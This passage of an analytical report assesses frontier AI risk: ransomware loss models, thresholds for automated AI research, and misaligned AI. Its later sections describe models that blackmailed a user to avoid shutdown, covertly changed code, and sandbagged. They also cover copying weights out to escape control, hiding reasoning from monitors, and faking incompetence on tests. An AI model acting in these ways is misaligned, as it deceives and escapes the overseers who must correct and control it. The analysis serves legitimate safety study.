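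Murray and colleagues, led by the research organisation SaferAI, have built networks of this kind with real estimates. The networks cover nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each scenario, the expected annual loss is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

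Their most detailed example covers ten-person gangs that use ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, locking the firms' files and demanding payment.

| Factor, with little or no AI | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | A small part of a larger criminal market |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | Three rough calculations, giving 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | The chances of succeeding at each stage, multiplied together |
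| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $165,000 in ransom on average, and $650,000 in recovery costs |

The product is about $102 million a year, from 128 successful attacks. About a fifth of this goes to the criminals. Victims spend most of the rest on getting their systems working again, so a tool that made ransomware only slightly more profitable could still cause a lot of additional damage.

Murray and colleagues could compare this estimate with real payments. If everyone in the wider ransomware market earned as much as these gangs, total ransoms would be about $600 million a year. A company that traces cryptocurrency counted $813 million in 2024. The match doesn't confirm each factor, since an overestimate of one could cancel an underestimate of another, but the comparison would have exposed a tenfold error in the total. No such check is possible for pandemics started by lone attackers.

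To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model able to solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then revised their estimates. This took so much work that the human experts covered only the small-firm ransomware scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5 role-playing five different experts.

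The simulated experts' estimates implied that the best AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur fraud. No single factor caused most of the increase across the scenarios. Expected losses fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts thought AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the method, because the experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, which cut off the most expensive possibilities and lowered the average.

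The models provided little evidence that AI was enabling ransomware gangs to attack large companies. The results for infrastructure were mixed. More attackers targeted large facilities as AI improved, but successful attacks increased less there than at small facilities.

The estimates are very uncertain. For small-firm ransomware with late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' 90 percent range runs from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. The baseline of $102 million is well inside that range, so these estimates can't establish whether AI had increased the harm, or by how much. Murray and colleagues also compared the simulated experts with human experts on this scenario. The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

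They also assume that attackers can use the AI without restrictions, and they don't model how defenders would respond. Both could make the estimates too high. On the other hand, the AI in the "current" estimates is now a year old. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the institute had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that rate.

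A commenter on the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* questions the need for test scores and would instead ask experts how much harm a particular model will do. This might well work better for a model that experts have already used. But estimates tied to test scores also apply to models that don't exist yet, and they let experts see which factor they disagree about.

### Is cybercrime catastrophic enough?

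OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have capability thresholds for cyberattacks. Most focus on extreme abilities, such as discovering unknown flaws or attacking well-defended networks without human help. Jackson and colleagues think this focus could lead companies to overlook smaller improvements that help ordinary criminals. Meta partly avoids this problem by including widespread economic damage from automated scams among the outcomes its thresholds cover.

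Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its catastrophic threat models, probably because its general criteria favour threats to global systems over kinds of attack that have done limited damage in the past. Cybercrime is expensive, but victims usually recover, and early attacks give defenders a chance to adapt. A company with limited staff could reasonably concentrate on dangers that leave no chance to recover or adapt.

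Leaving out cyberattacks is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's main criterion, expected damage. If AI increased global losses from cybercrime by 10 percent, the increase would be $50 billion a year, about three times the $16 billion a year expected from a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of another COVID-19. The comparison understates the pandemic risk because the $16 billion covers only the United States, but the amounts are close enough that the omission needs an explicit defence.

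CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reports that Anthropic is among those calling for urgent work on defences, so the omission doesn't mean that the company considers the threat minor. But Anthropic doesn't regularly publish assessments of the remaining risk from threats outside its priority list, as it does for those on the list.

### The predictions meet autumn 2026

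By late 2026, observers could compare some of these expectations with events. On 3 November, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Software companies were fixing far more flaws than before, and the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed over a thousand in one month. Yet experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), an article on the news site The Record.

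Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers had become faster and more persistent at lower cost. They were combining hacking software originally designed to test defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. They exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker.

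This fits the prediction that AI lets attackers carry out attacks with less time and effort. Rodriguez and colleagues had judged in early 2025 that models mainly helped attackers with speed and scale. It also supports their distinction between finding flaws and causing damage. The rise in attacks involved old weaknesses, and the surge in newly discovered ones had not yet led to a matching surge in attacks. The evidence is weaker for the other two pathways, in which AI enables new attackers or brings well-defended targets within reach. More attacks could come from new criminals or from the same ones working faster, and the use of familiar methods gives little reason to think that attackers can now breach well-defended targets.

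The rise is also a problem for thresholds based on extreme abilities, because these attackers didn't need such abilities. A frontier model developer can't prevent attacks that use someone else's open model, but it may be able to prevent some that use resold access to its own models.

### What the figures can attribute to AI

Investigators can often tell that an attacker used AI, for example from software left behind. To establish that AI caused the harm, they also have to estimate what the attacker would have done without it. In the phishing example, before the new filter, AI wrote 81 percent of the emails that succeeded. If the same attackers had sent ordinary emails instead, successes would have fallen by only about 70 percent, because some of the victims would have clicked anyway. If AI-written emails had been no better than others, AI would still have written 36 percent of the successful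 ones without causing any of the harm.

Trends in the totals are even harder to interpret, because cybercrime was changing quickly before AI could help much. Ransomware drove insured cyber losses from $500 million in 2019 to at least $4 billion a few years later, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. The security firm Secureworks found that the average time ransomware gangs spent inside a network before striking fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to under a day in 2023. It thought the gangs were probably trying to avoid detection. Even the timing of the rise in September 2026 doesn't show how much the models contributed, since better hacking software could have caused some of the rise.

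Reported attacks can also fall while the danger grows. The UK survey recorded fewer attacks in 2025 than the year before, because fewer small businesses identified phishing. Criminals may have sent fewer phishing emails, or more convincing ones that businesses didn't recognise.

Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because they record losses as well as attacks. Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) uses claims from more than 110,000 policyholders to separate the kinds of claim that AI has increased from those it hasn't yet affected. Coalition sells cyber insurance, so it has a financial interest in how worried its customers are, and insured firms may be better protected than others. Still, comparing losses from similar attacks with and without signs of AI would come much closer to measuring AI's effect than a national total does.

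In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC also predicted in November that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. An AI-assisted attack on a British power company by late 2028 would support this prediction. But to show that AI had let the attackers hit a target they otherwise couldn't, investigators would need evidence that the same attackers would have failed without it.

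## Automated AI research: from faster progress to catastrophe

A model that automates AI research writes code, runs experiments and trains other models, which AI companies already pay people to do. The work itself doesn't hurt anyone, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have capability thresholds for it because of what it could lead to. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google DeepMind's reason, which is that people could misuse such a model to obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely.

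Automated AI research is one step further from harm than the threats in the weapons and cyberattack models. Automation first has to speed up research or weaken people's control over it, and then one of those changes has to cause a catastrophe. Nobody can check the second step against experience because, unlike with ransomware, there are no victims to count. Most of the published evidence is about how much AI speeds up companies' research, which they can measure.

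### The three pathways in Anthropic's reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives three reasons to worry, and its August report repeats them almost unchanged.

One risk is that very fast progress could change who holds power, both within countries and between them. In Anthropic's example, an authoritarian government gains a self-reinforcing lead in AI, which becomes a lead in science and technology and then a much greater ability to wage war and watch citizens. Anthropic asserts these steps in a few sentences and doesn't argue for them. The example requires that rivals can't copy or steal the better models, and that factories and laboratories can turn the research into weapons before anyone can respond. Interviews for the August report suggest that AI wasn't yet speeding up physical technology much. According to Mowshowitz, one interviewee thought it had accelerated robotics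 research by 10 percent, and estimates for biotechnology showed little effect because physical work takes so long.

Anthropic also worries about models that develop dangerous goals while doing much of the research. It says they could cause "unbounded harm", up to humanity losing control of civilisation. Automating research gives such a model the opportunity to cause harm, but a claim of risk from this pathway also needs evidence about the model's goals, which tests of research skill don't provide. Mowshowitz objects that AI-led research can end badly without dangerous goals or any other particular failure. He leaves out the argument because his regular readers know it, so this claim, too, is unsupported in his review.

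Finally, automated AI research could speed up AI progress so much that many other dangers arrive in quick succession. This is the best-supported pathway because it requires no new kind of catastrophe. If a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen arrives in one year instead of four, vaccine makers and regulators have three fewer years to prepare.

Anthropic thinks the stakes could be several times higher here than in any of its other threat models. But its staff don't agree on a probability, and the report says only that effects this large are "at least plausible" once AI can automate nearly everything people do to advance research in key fields. Mowshowitz complains that the August report hardly discusses what would go wrong after AI starts building AI. He accepts the omission because agreeing that automation is risky may be enough for the report's purpose. Readers who doubt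 that automation is risky would still need the missing argument.

### Less oversight and less time to adapt

Clymer and colleagues describe the mechanisms in more detail, and discuss the dangers of handing research over to AI separately from the dangers of faster progress. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government.

By their definition, a company has automated most of its research if it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Competition may push companies to this point, and staff may then understand less about how their company trains and tests its models. Agents could sabotage safety work or divert computing power from experiments to other uses, such as searching for software flaws or copying themselves to other machines. A company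 would face these dangers even if its agents did all the work no faster than before.

A separate threshold covers speed. AI agents reach it if they can quickly, for example within a year, improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities, meaning the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They must do this with less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills.

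Clymer and colleagues argue that safety measures and governments would then lag much further behind. In 2025, the American and British government institutes tested models only before public release and had no way to track the ones companies used internally, so a company could go through several generations of models before any official saw one. They also argue that theft would become a much bigger problem, because a stolen model that can improve itself could become more dangerous every month, while an ordinary stolen model soon becomes outdated.

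These arguments are reasonable, but they assume that AI can improve that quickly. Clymer and colleagues suggest that agents could find algorithms that make them better at finding algorithms, or that models could generate training data that makes them better at generating training data. They call these ideas "speculative hypotheses" and say that agents may never reach the threshold for speed. A government also can't keep a lasting lead if its rivals keep stealing its models, so an analyst who considers theft more likely should usually consider Anthropic's pathway about power less likely, and vice versa.

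### How much faster is a doubling?

Anthropic measures progress by "effective scaleup", the combined gain from computing power and better algorithms. In its policy's example, each improves threefold in an ordinary year, for a ninefold combined gain. A year at double the pace brings two ordinary years' progress, an 81-fold gain.

The danger behind this early warning is that automation could compound and produce "something like a 10³–10¹⁰×" scale-up within a year. Anthropic considers this danger the most relevant to its decisions, according to a passage of the August report that Mowshowitz quotes. The passage gives the range as background to the company's thinking and doesn't derive it.

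Yearly gains multiply, so the figures of 81, 1,000 and 10 billion are closer together in years of progress than they look. Two ordinary years give 9 × 9 and three give 9 × 9 × 9, so a thousandfold gain equals about 3.1 ordinary years of progress (the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the logarithm of 9). The last two columns of the table assume that computing power still grows only threefold, since better software doesn't immediately increase the supply of chips.

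| Total gain in one year | Equivalent in ordinary years | Gain needed from algorithms | Equivalent in ordinary years of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 1 | 3-fold | 1 |
| 81-fold | 2 | 27-fold | 3 |
| 1,000-fold | 3.1 | 333-fold | 5.3 |
| 10 billion-fold | 10.5 | 3.3 billion-fold | 20 |

The pace at the bottom of Anthropic's range is therefore only a little over one and a half times the pace meant to serve as a warning, while the top would fit a decade of progress into a year. Mowshowitz describes the top as a billion times current rates. That figure is correct for the size of the gain, but the pace of progress, as the policy defines it, would be about ten times normal. Even doubling the pace of progress is a demanding standard if computing power grows as usual, because algorithms would have to improve at three times their normal pace.

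### Whether the feedback loop speeds up or fades

A doubling can grow into a thousandfold gain only if advances speed up later advances. Whether they do depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

Suppose AI does all the research at a company, and each time algorithms become twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The first doubling takes four months. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, twice as many researchers finish the second in three months, and the third takes two and a quarter. Efficiency has doubled five times after about 12 months and ten times after about 15, a roughly thousandfold gain. If each doubling instead needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes six months, the third takes nine, and the first five together take more than four years.

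(On paper, efficiency in the fast version becomes infinite in month 16, so something outside the example would have to stop it before then.)

In the fast version, the warning comes late. Five doublings from better algorithms and a threefold rise in computing power make the first year's gain 96-fold, just past Anthropic's threshold. Algorithms alone reach the thousandfold gain about three months later. Clymer and colleagues say most safety practices take over two years to prepare. Anthropic partly allows for this by planning to complete certain measures by the time its models reach the threshold, including ambitious security research and a full log of its critical AI development. Mowshowitz thinks the company isn't close to completing them all and that they wouldn't be enough anyway.

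### Waiting for chips and experiments

*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk about how AI might accelerate AI progress, discusses diminishing returns and two other bottlenecks. Many improvements help only once developers train a new model, and training takes time however fast the researchers think. Developers also have to test their ideas in expensive experiments, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. The talk argues that none of these bottlenecks is decisive and treats a significant acceleration as a real possibility.

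Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that AI progress would go 1.75 times as fast if AI let a company's staff work four times as fast. The author thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's models speed up its staff this much. If they did, the author's median forecast for AI that matches people at AI research would move from five years away to two and a half.

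A fourfold speed-up would bring a company close to Anthropic's threshold, but it wouldn't reveal how much further progress could accelerate. Two simple formulas, neither of them Redwood Research's, both fit the guess. If k is how many times faster the staff work, they are:

Fixed experiments: pace = 1 / (3/7 + 4/7k)

Flexible experiments: pace = k^0.404

If experiments are fixed, faster thinking can't shorten the three-sevenths of a project's time spent on them. Researchers who can adapt their experiments can partly make up for scarce computing power by designing better or smaller ones.

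| How much faster staff work | Pace with fixed experiments | Pace with flexible experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 times | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 times | 2.3 | 16 |

Anthropic's range starts at a pace of 3.1. If experiments are fixed, progress passes the doubling threshold but stalls at 2.3, below that range, so the warning is a false alarm. If experiments are flexible, progress reaches 3.1 once staff work about 17 times as fast. A company whose staff had sped up fourfold couldn't tell from its own pace of progress whether the fixed or the flexible formula applied.

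Anthropic accepts that computing power matters. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that current trends point to a system that can design its own successor "given enough compute", though it adds that this is not inevitable. Tom's Hardware reports that in Anthropic's most extreme scenario, where models can fully improve themselves, available computing power sets the pace almost entirely. This identifies the bottleneck but not how fast progress could be before reaching it. These arguments leave the extrapolation to 10³ or more possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

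### The February tests and the staff survey

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" in February because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating the work. That judgment was getting hard to support with tests. The model had completely or nearly saturated most tasks in one set of research exercises. In another, based on the kind of work Anthropic's researchers do, it scored 0.613. The designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher or engineer, so this score, just above the cutoff, did not rule it out. The model also solved about 21 of 45 hard software problems on average.

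Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether, with three months of improvements to the model's tools, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. Staff praised the model's "raw power" but said it lacked taste, couldn't manage itself through a week of loosely defined work, and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

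The same staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. If the median means they worked twice as fast, the two formulas imply that AI progress was 30 to 40 percent faster, well short of a doubling. Anthropic's tracking suggested that progress had been fairly steady for about a year, but the company had low confidence in this result.

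### METR's review

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) accepts Anthropic's conclusion but finds the report's evidence for it inadequate. METR had access to some unpublished material, including the survey questions.

The lowest answer on the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45 percent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 1 percent. Five of the 16 respondents had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and says they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this person as a no.

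METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone. But even without strong pressure, a company that follows up only with people whose answers imply more risk will tend to shift the result toward lower risk. Staff also read at the start of the survey that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached Anthropic's next safety level. METR's trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

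METR's more basic objection is that Anthropic was looking for the wrong thing. In METR's example, AI does all the engineering, runs every experiment and analyses the results, while people choose only the overall direction. The company would still need researchers, so its research would not be fully automated, but progress could be dramatically faster. In June, Anthropic said that Claude could already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, though it was much worse at choosing goals. This division of labour is similar to the one in METR's example, but still some way from it, because people had to specify the experiments.

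The AI critic Gary Marcus objects that faster coding under human direction isn't self-improvement, according to *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* (Tom's Hardware). He is right about the term, but if METR is right, research under human direction could still accelerate enough to be dangerous.

METR also wanted Anthropic to justify using AI research as an "early proxy" for every other field. METR thought the assumption was probably correct, but Anthropic had not argued that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in other fields, such as weapons research.

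METR agreed that the risk was very low because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of science. Public use provides good evidence about a released model, but there is no such evidence for models that a company keeps to itself, including one covered in Anthropic's August report. For future surveys, METR recommended asking more people and adding an answer such as "less than 1 percent". It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending, which might show an acceleration earlier.

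### The August score of 62.8 percent

By August, Anthropic had a harder test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of internal problems that staff had already solved. Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for internal use, scored 62.8 percent. Two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, scored 54.8 and 50.3 percent. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85 percent could fully substitute for its research staff.

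The 62.8 percent understates the share of the company's problems that Model 2 can diagnose, because Anthropic left out those that Mythos Preview solves reliably. If half the problems were left out and Model 2 can solve all of them, it can diagnose about 81 percent of the full set. But someone had already decided that each problem was worth solving, so the test doesn't measure the ability to set priorities, which staff had named as one of Opus 4.6's main weaknesses. A model could score 85 percent and still be unable to replace the researchers, or score less and still speed up their work enormously.

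On Anthropic's general index of capabilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He suspects this is too low because Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't give it many general skills. If so, the model that speeds up research the most might barely change the index, and the index could miss what the threshold is meant to catch.

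Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web. rud.is says the risk rating "stays" at "low" with noticeably less conviction, but February's report rated the risk "very low". Progress on the index had mostly followed its earlier trend, but the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Anthropic believes AI assistance did not cause that jump. This matters because Anthropic's threshold counts a doubling only if automation plausibly explains much of it, and METR later found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

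### Google DeepMind's finding and its chief's remarks

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed that score to more computing power and organisational investment.

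The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) attributes the remarks to the Financial Times and says he also credited this approach for the lab's quicker releases.

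The two statements don't have to conflict. The News International uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug later models, which requires much less capability than a model building its successor alone. AI can also be a major factor in a lab's progress without speeding it up, if progress would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic's threshold excludes that case. More frequent releases don't imply faster progress, because a company can divide the same gains among more models.

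For a threshold like Anthropic's, the October finding is the better evidence, because Google DeepMind compared its index with the earlier trend. It is weaker evidence about what happens once AI needs less help. People still take part in 88 percent of code changes, and their speed limits any feedback loop, so the index could look steady whether experiments are fixed or flexible.

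## Misaligned AI: why capability alone does not establish risk

In the threat models for weapons and cyberattacks, the people who intend harm are human attackers. Analysts may not know how many there are, but some exist, so an AI model that makes them more capable plausibly adds to the risk. This reasoning fails when the AI model itself is the source of the harm. A test may show that the model could hide a security flaw in a company's code, but a bank's senior programmers could also do that, and very few do.

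An argument that misaligned AI poses significant risk needs evidence of propensity and opportunity as well as capability. Propensity is the model's tendency to attempt something harmful. Opportunity depends on what the model can reach, such as code or computing power, and on whether people would stop an attempt in time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents inside four companies, sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

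A misaligned model can cause harm only if it has the capability, the tendency and the access to do so, so a developer can argue that the risk is low by showing that one of these is missing. The most convenient argument is that the model lacks the capability, because a model that cannot carry out sabotage won't succeed at it, whatever its tendencies or access. Once a model is capable enough, the developer has to show that it won't try or that it would fail, and both are harder to test than capability.

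### Measuring a tendency

Evaluators look for dangerous tendencies by putting models in staged situations. In simulated high-stakes scenarios that Anthropic published, models working as agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. In similar experiments a year earlier, models blackmailed a user to prevent a shutdown. These experiments are good evidence that models can behave this way, but poor evidence of how often they do so in ordinary use, since the researchers were looking for situations that would produce such behaviour.

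Even realistic tests can miss rare behaviour. If evaluators run 10,000 tests and see no sabotage, they can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. But if the company uses the model for 100 million tasks a year, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 30,000 acts of sabotage a year. To lower the limit to one act a year, the evaluators would have to run about 300 million tests without seeing sabotage, three times the number of real tasks in a year.

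Developers therefore can't rule out dangerous tendencies by sampling alone. They also need arguments about how such tendencies would arise in training and what traces they would leave. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the most detailed published attempt to make these arguments.

### Anthropic's definition of misalignment

The report applies the word "misaligned" to a computation in a particular context rather than to a whole model. According to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a computation is misaligned if it meets two conditions. First, a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Second, it influences the model's output or plausibly could. The computation doesn't have to be observable, so scheming would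 count even if the model wrote down none of its reasoning and its answer looked harmless.

This lets Anthropic describe a model that behaves well in most of its work and badly in the rest. But the definition refers to an understanding that nobody has yet and that might have to come from tools that don't exist. Mowshowitz would also change the first condition, because sometimes every available option breaks a law or a rule. He would count a computation as misaligned only if the reasonable person found it unjustified on reflection.

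The definition leaves out honest mistakes. The AI researcher Nate Soares has pointed out that a model that is careless when it launches copies of itself or trains a successor could therefore produce misaligned systems without any misaligned computation of its own.

Anthropic's eight pathways to catastrophe fall into four pairs.

| What the model does | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Interferes with safety research | Holding back effort across many tasks, known as sandbagging; undermining particular projects |
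| Helps future misaligned models | Leaving hidden flaws in code for them to use; poisoning their training data |
| Escapes control | Copying its own weights out of the company and running elsewhere; running unnoticed on the company's computers |
| Interferes with other institutions | Undermining research at other AI developers; undermining decisions in major governments |

In the first two pairs, most of the harm would come later, through other models. A year of undetected sandbagging might injure nobody but leave a company without the methods it needs to control a much stronger system. The expected harm of sandbagging therefore depends on forecasts about that later system, which no test of the present model can provide.

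Mowshowitz thinks many of the pathways require "cartoonish" villainy compared with what OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026, though he concedes that real villains have often been cartoonish too.

### From eight pathways to a rating of "low"

Anthropic uses "covered risk" for the risk from misalignment that arises without anyone intending it and does harm through one of the eight pathways. (Whether eight are enough is the separate question that its Claim 7 tries to answer.) It splits covered risk into three parts:

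covered risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Pervasive misalignment occurs across a wide range of inputs, so it should appear during training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment occurs only under conditions narrow enough that testing could plausibly miss it. Each part is the product of the table's three factors, which Anthropic rates in words.

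| Misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown context-dependent | Low in combination with harm | Low in combination with probability | Low |

For known misalignment, the argument depends on the kind of bad behaviour Anthropic has seen. Anthropic believes its models were trying too hard to complete their tasks, and it found no sign of hidden aims. Mowshowitz thinks this is reasonable as long as only catastrophic harm counts.

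Anthropic gives four reasons to think that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It didn't find any in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to detect. A model that misbehaved widely in use would probably have misbehaved in training too. Finally, Anthropic found no pervasive misalignment in its alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits it carries out before release.

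Anthropic's argument against context-dependent misalignment is similar to its argument against pervasive misalignment, but weaker, because rarer behaviour is easier to miss. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe by any of the pathways, and that current models aren't capable enough. Mowshowitz considers most of this an appeal to experience. He also doubts that the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is useful, because a model could be misaligned only when it is confident nobody is testing it. Such misalignment would count as context-dependent but could still affect most of the model's real work.

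The last column of the table covers safeguards. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause harm would probably have to make many attempts, that many of them would happen where the company is monitoring, and that the company would notice at least one and could then fix the problem. Repetition does help the defender if the attempts are independent. If each has a 10 percent chance of discovery, the company has a 65 percent chance of discovering at least one of ten attempts and a 99.5 percent chance of discovering at least one of fifty. But the attempts may not be independent, because they come from copies of the same model, and a trick that gets past the monitors once may get past them every time.

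Detecting one attempt in fifty also doesn't help if an earlier attempt did permanent damage. Anthropic therefore deals separately with irreversible threats, mainly a model that copies its weights out of the company or keeps running unnoticed inside it. Anthropic thinks it would probably stop both before they caused a catastrophe. Mowshowitz is unconvinced, and sees no reason to assume that an escape by the internal Model 2 would be harmless.

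### The claim that models cannot hide

Most of these ratings depend on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the mechanisms Anthropic uses to evaluate and control their behaviour. If models could hide their aims, the known misalignment might be more sinister than it looks, a clean record in earlier models and in the alignment assessment would be less reassuring, and monitors would be less likely to catch attempts to act on them. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

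In February, Anthropic started its argument with the alignment assessment and prior expectations about its models. It later put covert capabilities first, which was an improvement because it exposed an assumption that both the assessment and the expectations relied on.

The evidence for the claim comes mostly from tests, in which Anthropic's models do poorly at complicated reasoning that they don't write down, at keeping things out of their written reasoning (the "chain of thought"), at disguising their actions, and at choosing the right moments to misbehave. Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise these tests and fail them on purpose.

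Evaluators might still detect a model that fakes incompetence on these tests. A model can only do this if it is already good at hiding, and its predecessors presumably weren't. If scores have risen gradually from one model to the next, a sudden drop to zero would look suspicious. This defence is much weaker if capabilities jump, and Anthropic lists sudden change with scale among its report's limitations.

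In an experiment that bears on both sides of the dispute, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by whatever means worked. On a coding test, the trained model cheated more than the original. When researchers presented the same test as a check for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and it often wrote in its chain of thought that it was holding back because the test called for that. An evaluator who looked only at its behaviour under that description would have been misled, but reading the chain of thought could have revealed why it was holding back.

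### When finding nothing is reassuring

An audit that finds no misalignment is evidence that there is none if the audit would probably have found any that existed. Whether a clean audit reassures us therefore depends on how well a misaligned model could hide its misalignment.

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having dangerous goals before an audit. The audit never raises a false alarm, but it misses 5 percent of the misaligned models that can't hide their goals and 90 percent of those that can. In later use, safeguards fail to prevent 10 percent of the harm from a model that can't hide its goals and 90 percent of the harm from one that can. The table compares a world where no misaligned model can hide its goals with one where a fifth of them can.

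| | None can hide | One in five can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dangerous goals before the audit | 10% | 10% |
| Chance after a clean audit | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Unprevented share of harm, before the audit | 10% | 26% |
| Unprevented share of harm, after a clean audit | 10% | 75% |
| Chance × unprevented share, before | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Chance × unprevented share, after | 0.06% | 1.8% |

If no misaligned model can hide its goals, a clean audit cuts the risk by a factor of 18. If one in five can, it cuts the risk by less than a third, even though the chance of dangerous goals falls by three quarters. The audit removes the models that can't hide their goals, so a misaligned model that passes can probably get past the later safeguards too. Auditing more thoroughly in the same way would hardly help, because even an audit that caught every model unable to hide its goals would leave a 2 percent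 chance of dangerous goals.

Anthropic claims that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz disagrees because such misalignment, if it exists, has already escaped detection, so the safeguards probably aren't dealing with it. Anthropic doesn't rely much on this claim, since its case depends mainly on such misalignment being very unlikely.

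A good record is also less reassuring if a misaligned model would wait to cause harm until it expected to succeed. Until then, its record would look the same as that of a model with no bad intentions. Mowshowitz expects models to become able to do serious harm well before they decide to try, because a failed attempt would expose them. This worry applies only to models that plan ahead and care about outcomes far beyond the current task, and the incidents of 2026 mostly involved cruder behavior.

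### How the assessments changed

Anthropic published its first full assessment of the risk from misaligned AI in October 2025, as practice for later obligations under its scaling policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the models Anthropic had deployed that summer as very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

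In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* again accepted that the risk was "very low", this time for Claude Opus 4.6, but it relied on the fact that the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. According to METR's summary (2026), its main disagreement with Anthropic was that Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested, which would weaken the alignment assessment as evidence.

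A month later, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models, and said it needed to work faster on mitigations to keep risks low.

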